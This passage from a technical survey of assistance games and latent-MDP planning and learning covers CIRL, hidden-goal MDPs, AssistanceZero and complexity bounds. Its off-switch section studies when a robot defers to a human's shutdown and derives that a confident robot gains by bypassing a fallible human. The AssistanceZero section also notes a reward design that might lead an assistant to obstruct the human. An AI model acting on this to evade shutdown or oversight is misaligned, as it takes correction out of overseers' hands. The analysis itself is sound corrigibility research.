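- a set of actions for each player, Aᴴ and Aᴿ;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ);
- a hypothesis set Θ and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ);
- a joint distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the reward parameter;
- a discount factor γ.

The game starts with a random draw of s₀ and θ, and θ then stays fixed. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the distribution it came from. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see each other's actions. The robot's policy depends on the history of states and actions, so the robot does not observe the rewards.

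Both players try to maximise the human's reward, which differs from copying her reward function into the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning should bring her coffee, not want coffee for itself.

### From two players to one coordinator

Cooperative games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen. CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every CIRL game reduces to a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states.

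The single decision maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action aᴿ and gives the human a decision rule δ, which lists an action for every possible θ. The human looks up the true θ and does δ(θ). The POMDP has these parts:

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| State | (s, θ) |
| Action | (δ, aᴿ) |
| Observation | the new state s′ and the human's action aᴴ |
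| Reward | R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) |

This again uses the augmented state, with a larger set of actions. The reduction loses nothing because, given the shared history, any deterministic policy for the human is a list of what she would do under each θ.

When the human acts, the coordinator rules out every θ for which δ prescribes something else:

b′(θ) = b(θ) ÷ N if δ(θ) = aᴴ, and 0 otherwise

N rescales the probabilities, and the transition probability cancels as before. The coordinator and the robot have seen the same things, so they have the same belief. Since (s, b) is a sufficient statistic, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on s and b, and the human's depends only on s, b and θ.

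Suppose the workshop's customer chooses a red or a blue label before week 1, at no cost, and the owner will see no payments. She now wants the products to be worth as much as possible to him, so the two share a reward. Two of her four possible decision rules give the same colour under θ1 and θ2, so the owner learns nothing, makes C twice and earns 12. The other two give different colours, which reveals θ and raises the average total to 18.

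Red means θ1 under one of these rules and θ2 under the other. If the customer follows one rule and the owner assumes the other, the owner makes a worthless product twice and the total is 0. The coordinator avoids this by choosing δ for both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the optimal pair as the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. They leave open how two independent players would arrive at it.

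Both players must also see the ordinary state for the count of |S| × |Θ| hidden states to hold. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games without this restriction. In general, when each player makes private observations, the coordinator's hidden state must also include the history of those observations.

### When the human is part of the environment

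*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines an older model, the hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant helps an agent whose actions it can see but whose goal it cannot. The agent follows a fixed policy, so only the assistant makes decisions and no coordinator is needed. The agent's policy serves as the feedback rule, and the earlier construction applies unchanged.

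In the label example, the customer might pick the colour he likes, which is red with probability 0.8 under θ1 and 0.2 under θ2. His choice is then worth as much to the owner as an answer that is correct 80% of the time, and she can expect 14.4. If he chose the label to inform her instead, she could expect 18. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the key difference between the models is that a human who is part of the environment has no incentive to teach.

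The problem remains hard even when the human's behavior is fixed. Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* shows that choosing the best action in a finite-horizon hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even if nothing in the environment is random. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with problem size. The paper also defines a more restricted class, in which the human accepts the assistant's action when it helps and can easily ignore it otherwise.

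### Paperclips and staples

In the earlier office-supplies example, p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q, and the robot has a uniform prior on θ. The human moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips.

The robot then works alone, so it can plan with the mean reward function. If its mean for θ is m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 90m. It should make 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9 (so that 90m is more than 50), 90 staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

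Suppose the human ignores the robot and maximises her own immediate reward. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above 1/2, and one of each only if it is exactly 1/2. This is the "demonstration by expert" that ordinary IRL assumes. A robot that expects this behaviour will infer a mean of 1/4 for θ when it sees two staples, and so make 90 staples. It will make 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips, and 50 of each if it sees one of each.

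The human can do better once she knows how the robot will respond. The total reward from both players' output is 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ) if she makes two staples, 92θ if she makes two paperclips, and 1 + 50 = 51 if she makes one of each. Making one of each is better than making two staples if θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446), and better than making two paperclips if θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554).

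| θ | Two staples | One of each | Two paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 55.20 | 51 | 36.80 |
| 0.49 | 46.92 | 51 | 45.08 |
| 0.60 | 36.80 | 51 | 55.20 |

At θ = 0.49, making one of each lowers the value of her own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50. The robot's best responses stay the same when she behaves this way, because its mean estimate of θ is about 0.22 after two staples and 1/2 after one of each.

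Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the human's best reply to a robot that expects one. In this example, though, teaching is only slightly better than an expert demonstration. Averaged over the prior, the players earn 51.5 if the robot learns nothing from the human, 69 if she gives an expert demonstration, and about 69.27 if she makes her best reply. They would earn about 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start.

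Teaching can matter more when a demonstration has to convey several things. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then starts from a random position and moves by itself. The reward at each position is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest near its own centre. The robot knows the features but has to infer the weights, θ.

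Computing the human's exact best reply would be too slow, so the experiment used an approximation. The simulated teacher chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and η sets how much weight communication gets against reward. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the area of highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. The teacher visits both areas of high reward.

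The experiment compared the expert and the teacher on the same 500 random values of θ for each number of features. The main measure was regret, the value the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true θ. The other two measures compared the inferred reward with the true one, and the paths that each predicts. The teacher did better on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each).

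A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot can learn nothing about the reward from behaviour it assumes is random, and if it assumes the behaviour is optimal, many reward functions predict the same path. Both experiments used simulated humans, so they show that teaching would help this kind of robot, but not that people teach this way.

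### Removing an exponential factor

The coordinator chooses among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| actions at every step, since a decision rule assigns one of |Aᴴ| actions to each θ. If each player has three actions, the coordinator has 27 choices with two possible reward functions and 2,187 with six. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to avoid searching through the decision rules.

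Their method uses the fact that the human knows θ. Fix the robot's current action and its plan for responding to each human action. Write g(θ, a) for the expected total that follows if the human does a when the truth is θ. The coordinator wants the decision rule that maximises

Σ b(θ) g(θ, δ(θ))

Each term depends only on the action δ prescribes for that term's θ, so the coordinator can maximise the terms separately. With three actions and six reward functions, this takes 6 × 3 = 18 evaluations instead of a search through 3⁶ = 729 rules.

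The Bellman update changes accordingly. Let σ be a plan in which the robot does aᴿ now and follows the plan v(aᴴ) after seeing the human do aᴴ. With a reward that depends only on the state and θ, as in Malik and colleagues' version, the plan's value is

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ maxₐᴴ Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

where the sum runs over s′. The maximum stands for the human's best reply, so only the robot's |Aᴿ| actions remain to search over. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting robot policy is still optimal.

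The human does not have to be perfectly rational, either. An average over her actions, weighted by the probability that she takes each one, can replace the maximum. The method requires only that these probabilities depend on the actions' values to her. In the common Boltzmann model, they are proportional to exp(β × value), and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking game. The human wants one of several recipes, the robot does not know which, and at each step each player adds one ingredient or waits. With two ingredients, the computing times in seconds were:

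| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.158 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.307 |

With three ingredients the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

The solutions contain signals that nobody programmed. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). Under the optimal policies, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting doesn't advance the recipe, but adding bread could confuse the robot because both recipes need it. The robot infers from her waiting that she does not want soup. The pair always completed the right recipe. When the human ignored the robot and the robot used IRL, they failed up to half the time.

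Much of this advantage depends on how the human behaves. In games with four recipes, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time when the simulated human taught, even if she made random mistakes. When she acted as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was not. A pilot study with real people gave some signs that they do teach, though Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

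### Free signals and learned conventions

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes games in which the human loses nothing by teaching. In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants one of two shapes. The first has both new blocks at the side, and the second has one at the side and one on top.

An ordinary IRL robot assumes that a human who wants the second shape is equally likely to place her block in either position, since both are correct. If it gives the first shape a prior probability b and sees her place a block at the side, its belief becomes

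b ÷ [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes the second shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a human who wants the first shape cannot get it, however she plays.

A robot that expects to be taught avoids the problem. A human who wants the second shape can put her block on top without losing reward, which leaves "side" as a clear signal for the first shape. The robot then responds correctly whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fisac find this convention by computing the human's best reply to a slightly noisy IRL robot, and then the robot's best reply to that human. The noise matters because, if the IRL robot always took its preferred action, a human who wanted the second shape would get it either way and have no reason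 to prefer "top".

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of replies gives an optimal solution when each goal has its own signals and signaling never reduces the reward. The office-supplies game doesn't meet the second condition because the human gives up some output to signal that θ is 0.49. They also don't address games in which one action is the best signal for several goals. They tested the method by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

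*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how two players could learn a convention over many rounds. Each round has its own θ, which only the human sees. She acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both see the reward. With 10 possible values of θ and three actions for each player, there are 3¹⁰ ways to assign a human action to each θ and 3³ ways to assign a response to each human action, or about 1.6 million pairs of strategies.

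Their algorithms run in polynomial time, and over many rounds the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is compatible with the result of Malik and colleagues, whose method quickly finds the human's best reply to a given robot plan but still has to search through the robot's plans. The guarantee holds only if the human follows her half of the procedure. The assistant can use any of a range of standard learning algorithms.

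### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with roughly ten reward functions at most. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ reward functions in the video game Minecraft. The human wants to build a particular house, and the assistant does not know which. They share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air). An action that brings the grid one block closer to the house earns 1, and a wrong placement or removal earns −1.

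AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict, from the history so far, which block type belongs at each position. This takes 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, whereas no program could store one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The same network predicts the human's next action, estimates the value of the situation and suggests actions for the assistant. A tree search uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, as in AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess.

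Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes no separate predictions. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, apparently because most early attempts to place a block were wrong and reduced its reward. Even the best of several adjusted versions built only 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building.

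Training also requires a model of the human. They recorded five people building houses and compared eight models. Models that simply maximised reward built faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. The model they chose combines imitation of the recordings with planning. With this simulated human, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
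|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts and copies the human's next actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house alone and with three assistants. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero would remove the other excess blocks.

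The assistant is a best reply to a fixed model of the human, so AssistanceZero solves something closer to a hidden-goal MDP than to the full CIRL game. The assistant can respond to any teaching the model learned from the recordings, but the two players do not work out new signals together. Laidlaw and colleagues also assume for simplicity that the human acts only on s and θ, and cite the CIRL paper as showing that some optimal policy has this form. In that paper's result, however, the human's policy can also depend on the robot's belief, and sometimes it has to. For example, a customer with two label colours can identify one of four valuations by choosing two labels in a row, but not if the ordinary state stays the same and he must therefore behave the same way both times.

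### Letting the human switch the robot off

The smallest assistance game has a single decision about whether to defer. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can take an action that is worth u to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

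*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this uncertainty with the Harsanyi transformation, a standard device in game theory. Nature first draws u from a known distribution, and both players know the rules of the game that follows. The unknown utility becomes a hidden part of the state, as θ does in a POMDP.

Acting at once is worth E[u], and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. For every possible u, max(u, 0) is at least u and at least 0. Taking averages preserves both inequalities, so

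E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. If u is 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7. The robot learns from her decision whether u is positive, and the difference of 3 is the value of that information.

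The result rests on the assumption that the human allows the action exactly when it is good for her. If the switch went off at random, as if struck by lightning, waiting would bring no information and could not beat the better of the other options. The mathematics also gives the robot a reason to bypass a human who makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability ε, whether u is 10 or −10. Waiting is then worth

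0.7 × 10(1 − ε) − 0.3 × 10ε = 7 − 10ε

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if ε is below 0.3. If the robot gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95, acting is worth 9, and waiting is better only if ε is below 0.05. With these equal stakes, the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be acting alone. A robot that is certain the action is good should never wait for someone who might stop it by mistake.

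Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates the human's utilities from what she communicates. It similarly finds that the robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational. If she is not, the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities. As the numbers above show, uncertainty may not be enough, because the robot also has to be right about how often she makes mistakes.

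## The cost of planning and learning in the enlarged problem

The workshop owner can find her best plan by hand because she has only two candidate valuations, three products and two weeks. Larger problems are still hard with θ in the state, and how hard depends on what the decision maker knows at the start. If she knows the hypothesis set and the prior, she only has to plan, which takes computing time. If she must first estimate the candidate reward functions and how common each one is, she also needs many customers to learn from.

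### Counting plans

A complete plan specifies what to make now and after every possible payment. As before, the plan's value is a straight line in the owner's belief, and the value function equals the highest line at each belief. POMDP researchers describe each line by an α-vector, which lists the plan's expected total under each θ. For example, the α-vector of "make A, then A again after 10 or B after 0" is (20, 8).

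The number of lines to compare grows very fast. Suppose the owner has n plans for the weeks after this one. Product A can pay 10 or 0, and she can choose any of the n plans to follow each payment, so n² plans start with A. Another n² start with B, and n start with C, since C always pays 6.

| Weeks left | Complete plans | Pieces in the value function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | 903 | 2 |
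| 4 | 1,631,721 | 2 |

In general, with |A| actions and |O| possible observations after each, making the problem one step longer turns n plans into |A| × n^|O| plans. Exact methods discard the plans that are not best at any belief. In the workshop, they discard almost all of them, because one payment for A or B removes all the uncertainty. When payments are noisy, many more plans can be best at some belief, and an exact method has to find them all.

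Starting from the current belief and considering only what can happen next can take less computation. In a ten-week contract, the owner can choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of products. Since θ stays fixed, each sequence leads to one history under θ1 and one under θ2. The two differ unless she makes only C, giving 118,097 possible histories. These lead to only three beliefs (1/2, 0 and 1), so the owner can merge histories that lead to the same belief. A Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state includes a table of transition counts, allows less merging. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put the number of reachable hyper-states at |S|ᵗ for a horizon of t steps, if any state can follow any other. With 10 states and 12 steps, that is a trillion.

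### The worst case

Planning in a POMDP with a fixed horizon is PSPACE-complete in general. One might hope that the augmented problem is easier, since the decision maker sees s and only θ is hidden, and θ never changes. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, study problems of this shape. In a latent MDP, nature draws one MDP from a list at the start of each episode, and the decision maker sees the state but not which MDP she is in. This is a POMDP on pairs (s, m), where m is the index of the MDP and stays fixed. They cite a proof that finding the best policy is still PSPACE-hard, even for someone who knows the whole list and the frequencies. (The hardness of hidden-goal MDPs, where an assistant has to infer a fixed goal, is a similar result.)

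In their formal model, the MDPs have different transitions but share a known reward function. The model also covers random rewards that depend on m if the decision maker sees them, because the modeler can store the latest reward in the state.

Planning is easier when the candidate MDPs are easy to tell apart. Chen and colleagues call a latent MDP δ-strongly separated if, for every state and action, the next-state distributions of any two candidates are at least δ apart in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Their planner considers full histories for the first W steps, then guesses the most likely MDP and follows the best policy for it. With L candidates and a permitted loss of ε, W must be about 2 ln(L/ε) ÷ δ², and the running time grows roughly as (SA)^W, where SA is the number of states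 times the number of actions.

That is still a lot of work. With two candidates, δ = 0.5, 20 state-action pairs, ε = 0.1 and rewards scaled so that no total exceeds 1, W is about 24, and 20²⁴ is about 1.7 × 10³¹. Chen and colleagues also prove that a much faster general method is unlikely, because it would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. These results concern the hardest instances, and particular instances, such as the workshop, can be easy.

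### Planning approximately

Posterior sampling avoids planning over beliefs. The decision maker draws one θ from her current belief, solves the ordinary MDP as if that θ were the true one, and follows the solution for a while. She then updates her belief with what she saw and draws again. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace the method for MDPs to Malcolm Strens in 2000. For bandits, it is called Thompson sampling.

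An owner who starts with a belief of 1/2 and uses posterior sampling makes A or B with equal probability in the first week, and earns 4.5 on average. Either payment reveals θ, so she earns 9 a week from then on. The best plan earns 5 in the first week and 9 a week afterwards, so she loses 0.5 on average, however long the contract is.

The loss is larger when she learns less from her actions. C is not the best product under either candidate, so she never chooses it with posterior sampling. If she sees no payments for two weeks, she earns 9 instead of 12. She would also never pay for information, because she plans as if she already knew θ. If she could learn θ before week 1 for a price of 1, the best plan would be worth 17, but she would still earn 13.5 with posterior sampling.

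Tree search does take the value of information into account. In BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning), which Arthur Guez and colleagues published in 2012, the planner runs many imaginary futures from the current state and belief. Each simulation works as follows:

1. Draw one θ from the current belief and use it throughout the simulation.
2. At each history that the tree already contains, choose the action with the highest value of Q + c√(ln n ÷ nₐ). Q is the action's average total so far, n counts the visits to this history, nₐ counts the times the planner tried this action there, and c sets how much it favours actions it has rarely tried.
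3. On reaching a new history, try an untested action and finish the simulation with a simple default policy.
4. Update the averages along the path.

After the last simulation, the planner takes the action with the best average, observes the real outcome, and searches again. It doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree because it chooses actions based on the simulated history and not directly on θ, so the simulations that reach a given history contain each θ in the proportions that Bayes' rule would give.

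This method is less accurate when planning time is short. Suppose the owner's planner has just begun and still picks products for the second week at random. It then estimates that starting with A is worth 10 and starting with C is worth 11. Once it has learned to make A after a payment of 10 and B after a payment of 0, its estimate for starting with A rises to 14, while the estimate for C rises to 12. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that the estimates converge to the optimal Bayesian values, and that BAMCP did better than posterior sampling and several other methods in simulations. But the planner can underestimate an action for a long time if the benefits come only after a long, precise sequence of later choices.

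Another approach limits the decision maker's memory. A finite-state controller has a few memory states, each with its own action, and moves between them according to what it observes. Two memory states are enough for the workshop at a belief of 1/2, one for making A until A pays 0 and one for making B after that. The designer can evaluate a controller by solving one equation for each pair of an ordinary state and a memory state, and then adjust the controller to raise its value. But a controller cannot carry out a plan that needs more memory than it has, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues think that many real problems would need far too many memory states.

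A planner can also keep its belief fixed while planning and add a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. In one method, the bonus is β ÷ (1 + n) after n observations of a state and action. The planner then solves only an ordinary MDP at each step, and comes close to the best Bayesian plan in all but a limited number of steps. But the bonus depends on how often the planner has tried an action, not on whether the result could change a later decision. An owner who used it for every product would get a bonus for making C, although she already knows what C pays.

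### Merging similar beliefs

Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, keep the belief in the state but make it coarser. They call the belief about the environment the epistemic state. Their decision maker has a finite list of candidate environments that includes the true one. For simplicity, they treat only the transitions as unknown, but they note that the reward function could be unknown instead or as well.

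Since beliefs are continuous, their starting point is a fine grid of probabilities. Working backwards over the grid takes a number of operations proportional to

(hyperstates) × (actions) × (states) × (candidates) × (steps)

where each hyperstate pairs an ordinary state with a belief on the grid. Suppose there are 10 states, 2 actions, 5 candidates and 20 steps. If the grid moves in tenths, there are 1,001 beliefs and the product is about 20 million. If it moves in hundredths, there are about 4.6 million beliefs and the product is about 92 billion.

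One way to reduce computation is to stop planning over beliefs once the belief is certain, since the best policy from then on is the one for the MDP that remains. Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon as the worst-case number of steps needed to reach certainty. Given this number, a planner can solve each candidate MDP separately, use those solutions as end values, and work backwards over beliefs only for the steps before the horizon. However, the worst case covers bad policies too. The workshop's information horizon is infinite because an owner who always makes C never learns anything, even though her best plan reveals θ in a week.

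Epistemic state abstraction groups nearby beliefs into cells, and the planner treats all the beliefs in a cell as the same. This makes the problem smaller and can also shorten the information horizon. Suppose each observation favours one of two candidates by 4 to 1. Two observations that agree raise the belief in the favoured candidate from 0.5 to 0.94. Exact beliefs never reach 1, but a planner whose top cell covers everything above 0.9 can treat the matter as settled at that point, and it will be wrong about 6% of the time.

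Arumugam and Singh prove that with rewards between 0 and 1, a horizon of H steps and cells of radius δ, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 4δ(H − 1)H². For ten steps, this bound is 3,600δ. The total reward over ten steps can't exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 1/360. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

Coarse cells can also prevent learning. Suppose the planner rounds beliefs to the nearest tenth, and each observation would move a belief of 0.5 to 0.54. The planner rounds it back to 0.5 every time, so its belief is still 0.5 after ten such observations, when the correct belief is 0.83. A plan that depends on gathering many small pieces of evidence then looks worthless.

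### Learning the candidates from many customers

Now suppose the owner serves a long series of customers, each with a two-week contract and a fixed valuation. She knows neither the possible valuations nor how common they are. If she estimated both from past customers, the valuations would give her the rows of her table, and their frequencies would give her the prior for her next customer.

Researchers study this as a reward-mixing MDP. Each episode has H steps and uses one of M reward functions, drawn at the start with fixed probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for all M functions, and the decision maker sees her rewards but not which function was drawn. In the workshop, each customer is one episode and H is 2.

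Recording only the average payment for each product would fail for the two populations of customers below. The payments are for A, B and C in that order, and each valuation has probability 1/2.

| Population | Valuations | Average payments | Best plan | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or | (10, 0, 6) and (0, 8, 6) | 5, 4, 6 | A, then A after 10 or B after 0 | 14 |
| Both-or-neither | (10, 8, 6) and (0, 0, 6) | 5, 4, 6 | A, then A after 10 or C after 0 | 13 |

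The averages are identical, but the best response to a failure of A differs between the populations. An owner who used the either-or plan on the both-or-neither population would earn 10, which is less than the 12 from making C twice. To tell the populations apart, she has to sell A and B to the same customer, because exactly one of the two products pays in the either-or population, while both or neither pay in the other. If these are the only possible populations, one such customer is enough.

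Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, show how correlations recover the reward functions when M = 2, both functions are equally common, and every reward is 0 or 1. Write p₁(x) and p₂(x) for the chance of a reward at state-action pair x under each function, p₊(x) for their average and p₋(x) for half their difference. Then for any two pairs x and y,

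E[r(x) r(y)] − p₊(x) p₊(y) = p₋(x) p₋(y)

The decision maker can estimate every quantity on the left-hand side from data. If she knows the left-hand side for every x and y, she has the outer product of the vector p₋ with itself, so she can recover p₋ except for its overall sign. The probabilities under the two functions are p₊ + p₋ and p₊ − p₋, so reversing the sign of p₋ only swaps the functions' labels.

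In practice, the learner may never see some pairs of state-actions in the same episode. If a road forks, no single trip reveals the rewards on both branches, so the data cannot determine the two reward functions. Kwon and colleagues prove that she can still find a nearly optimal policy, because no policy can visit both branches in one episode. Their algorithm explores pairs according to how easily a policy can reach both, finds a model whose correlations fit the data, and plans in that model. The number of episodes it needs grows with (SA)², and they prove that no method can avoid this.

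### More candidates and higher-order correlations

With more than two reward functions, looking at them in pairs may not be enough. Suppose a workshop has three products, each of which either works for a customer or doesn't. In one population, the number of products that work for a customer is always even, and in another it is always odd. Each population has four possible patterns, all equally common. In both populations, each product works for half the customers and each pair works for a quarter. The populations differ only in how often all three products work for the same customer, which is never in the even population and a quarter of the time in the odd one. If a customer has liked two products, the owner should avoid the third in the even population and choose it in the odd one.

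Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, solve the problem for any M. They estimate the correlations of up to d rewards from the same episode, where

d = min(2M − 1, H)

The 2M − 1 comes from comparing the true model with an estimated one, each with M reward functions. If two models have M₁ and M₂ reward functions and agree on all correlations of up to M₁ + M₂ − 1 rewards, every policy produces the same distribution of histories in both. No episode has more than H rewards, so longer correlations don't matter. When H = 1, the formula gives d = 1, so the mean reward function is enough for making the single choice.

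To come within ε of the best expected total, their algorithm needs at most about (SA)^d ÷ ε² episodes, multiplied by a factor that depends on d, H and the number of possible reward values. With 20 state-action pairs and a long horizon, the main term grows like this:

| Reward functions, M | d | (SA)^d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 9 | about 5.1 × 10¹¹ |

If ε is 0.1, dividing by ε² multiplies each of these by 100. When there are two equally common reward functions, the exponent falls from 3 to 2, because the averages and pairwise correlations then determine the correlations among three rewards.

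Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Kwon and colleagues prove a lower bound of (SA)^Ω(√M) ÷ ε², where Ω(√M) means at least some constant times √M when M is large. Their hard case resembles a combination lock. At each step, every action but one gives a reward with probability 1/2. Rewards from the correct actions also look like coin flips, alone or in any incomplete combination, and only the full correct sequence gives rewards with a different joint distribution. Getting most of the sequence right therefore tells the decision maker nothing, and she has to try almost all of the sequences. The true exponent could lie anywhere between order √M and 2M − 1.

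When rewards are deterministic for each candidate, as in the owner's table, the exponent falls to order log M. But these bounds apply to the number of episodes, not computing time. A brute-force search for a model that fits all the correlations could take time exponential in SA, and Kwon and colleagues leave a faster method to future work. After fitting the model, the decision maker still has to plan in it.

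### When the transitions differ as well

If the hidden draw also affects the transitions, the decision maker can no longer learn them separately and then use them to reach the combinations she wants to test. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gives the first algorithm for this general case that doesn't need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon H, provided that M is fixed and H is above 2M. The algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and looks for a policy for which two of them make different predictions. It then collects new data by switching between such policies at up to 2M − 1 points in an episode, and discards the models that fit badly. When the remaining models make close enough predictions for every policy it might test, it plans with any one of them.

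"Tractable" here means polynomial in the numbers of states and actions for a fixed M. The upper bound on the number of episodes contains the factor (S⁶A⁴)^(2M−1), which is S¹⁸A¹² for M = 2. With 10 states and 2 actions, this factor is about 4 × 10²¹, before the terms for the horizon and the accuracy. The known lower bound is of order (SA)^M, or 400 in this example. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of episodes grows, but it cannot be used to estimate how many a practical system would need.

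Long episodes also make learning easier, because the decision maker can work out which MDP she is in before the episode ends. For δ-strongly separated latent MDPs, Chen and colleagues show that learning from a polynomial number of episodes requires a horizon of at least order ln(L/ε) ÷ δ², and that a slightly longer horizon is sufficient. With five candidates (L = 5) and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 16 for δ = 0.5 and about 390 for δ = 0.1. A longer horizon does not make planning any faster, however.

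The workshop fails the strong separation condition because C yields 6 under every valuation. It comes closer to meeting a weaker condition that Chen and colleagues also study, which requires only that an optimal policy separate the candidates. Under this condition, their learning result also assumes that the decision maker already knows a policy that separates the candidates. An owner who knows that A and B are informative has such a policy, but one who has to discover this does not.

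All these bounds assume that the hidden draw stays fixed during an episode. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) considers a hidden context that evolves over time, and cites earlier models in which the context follows its own Markov chain. Such changes weaken the correlations the learner relies on. If a customer's valuation never changes, the covariance between the payment for A in one week and for B in the other is −20 in the either-or population and +20 in the both-or-neither population. If the valuation switches between weeks with probability 0.1, the covariances become −16 and +16, so the owner needs more customers to tell the populations apart. If the probability is 0.5, both covariances are zero, and the first payment no longer helps her choose the second product.

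## Uncertainty that remains in the prior

An owner who serves a long series of customers can estimate how common each valuation is, but with one new customer she has only her prior, and her best first product depends on it. If she sees the payments, she should start with A when b, her prior probability of θ1, is above 4/9 and with B when it is below.

Adding θ to the state does not settle what probability the decision-maker should initially assign to each candidate reward function. That starting belief is an input to a POMDP, just as the reward function is an input to an MDP.

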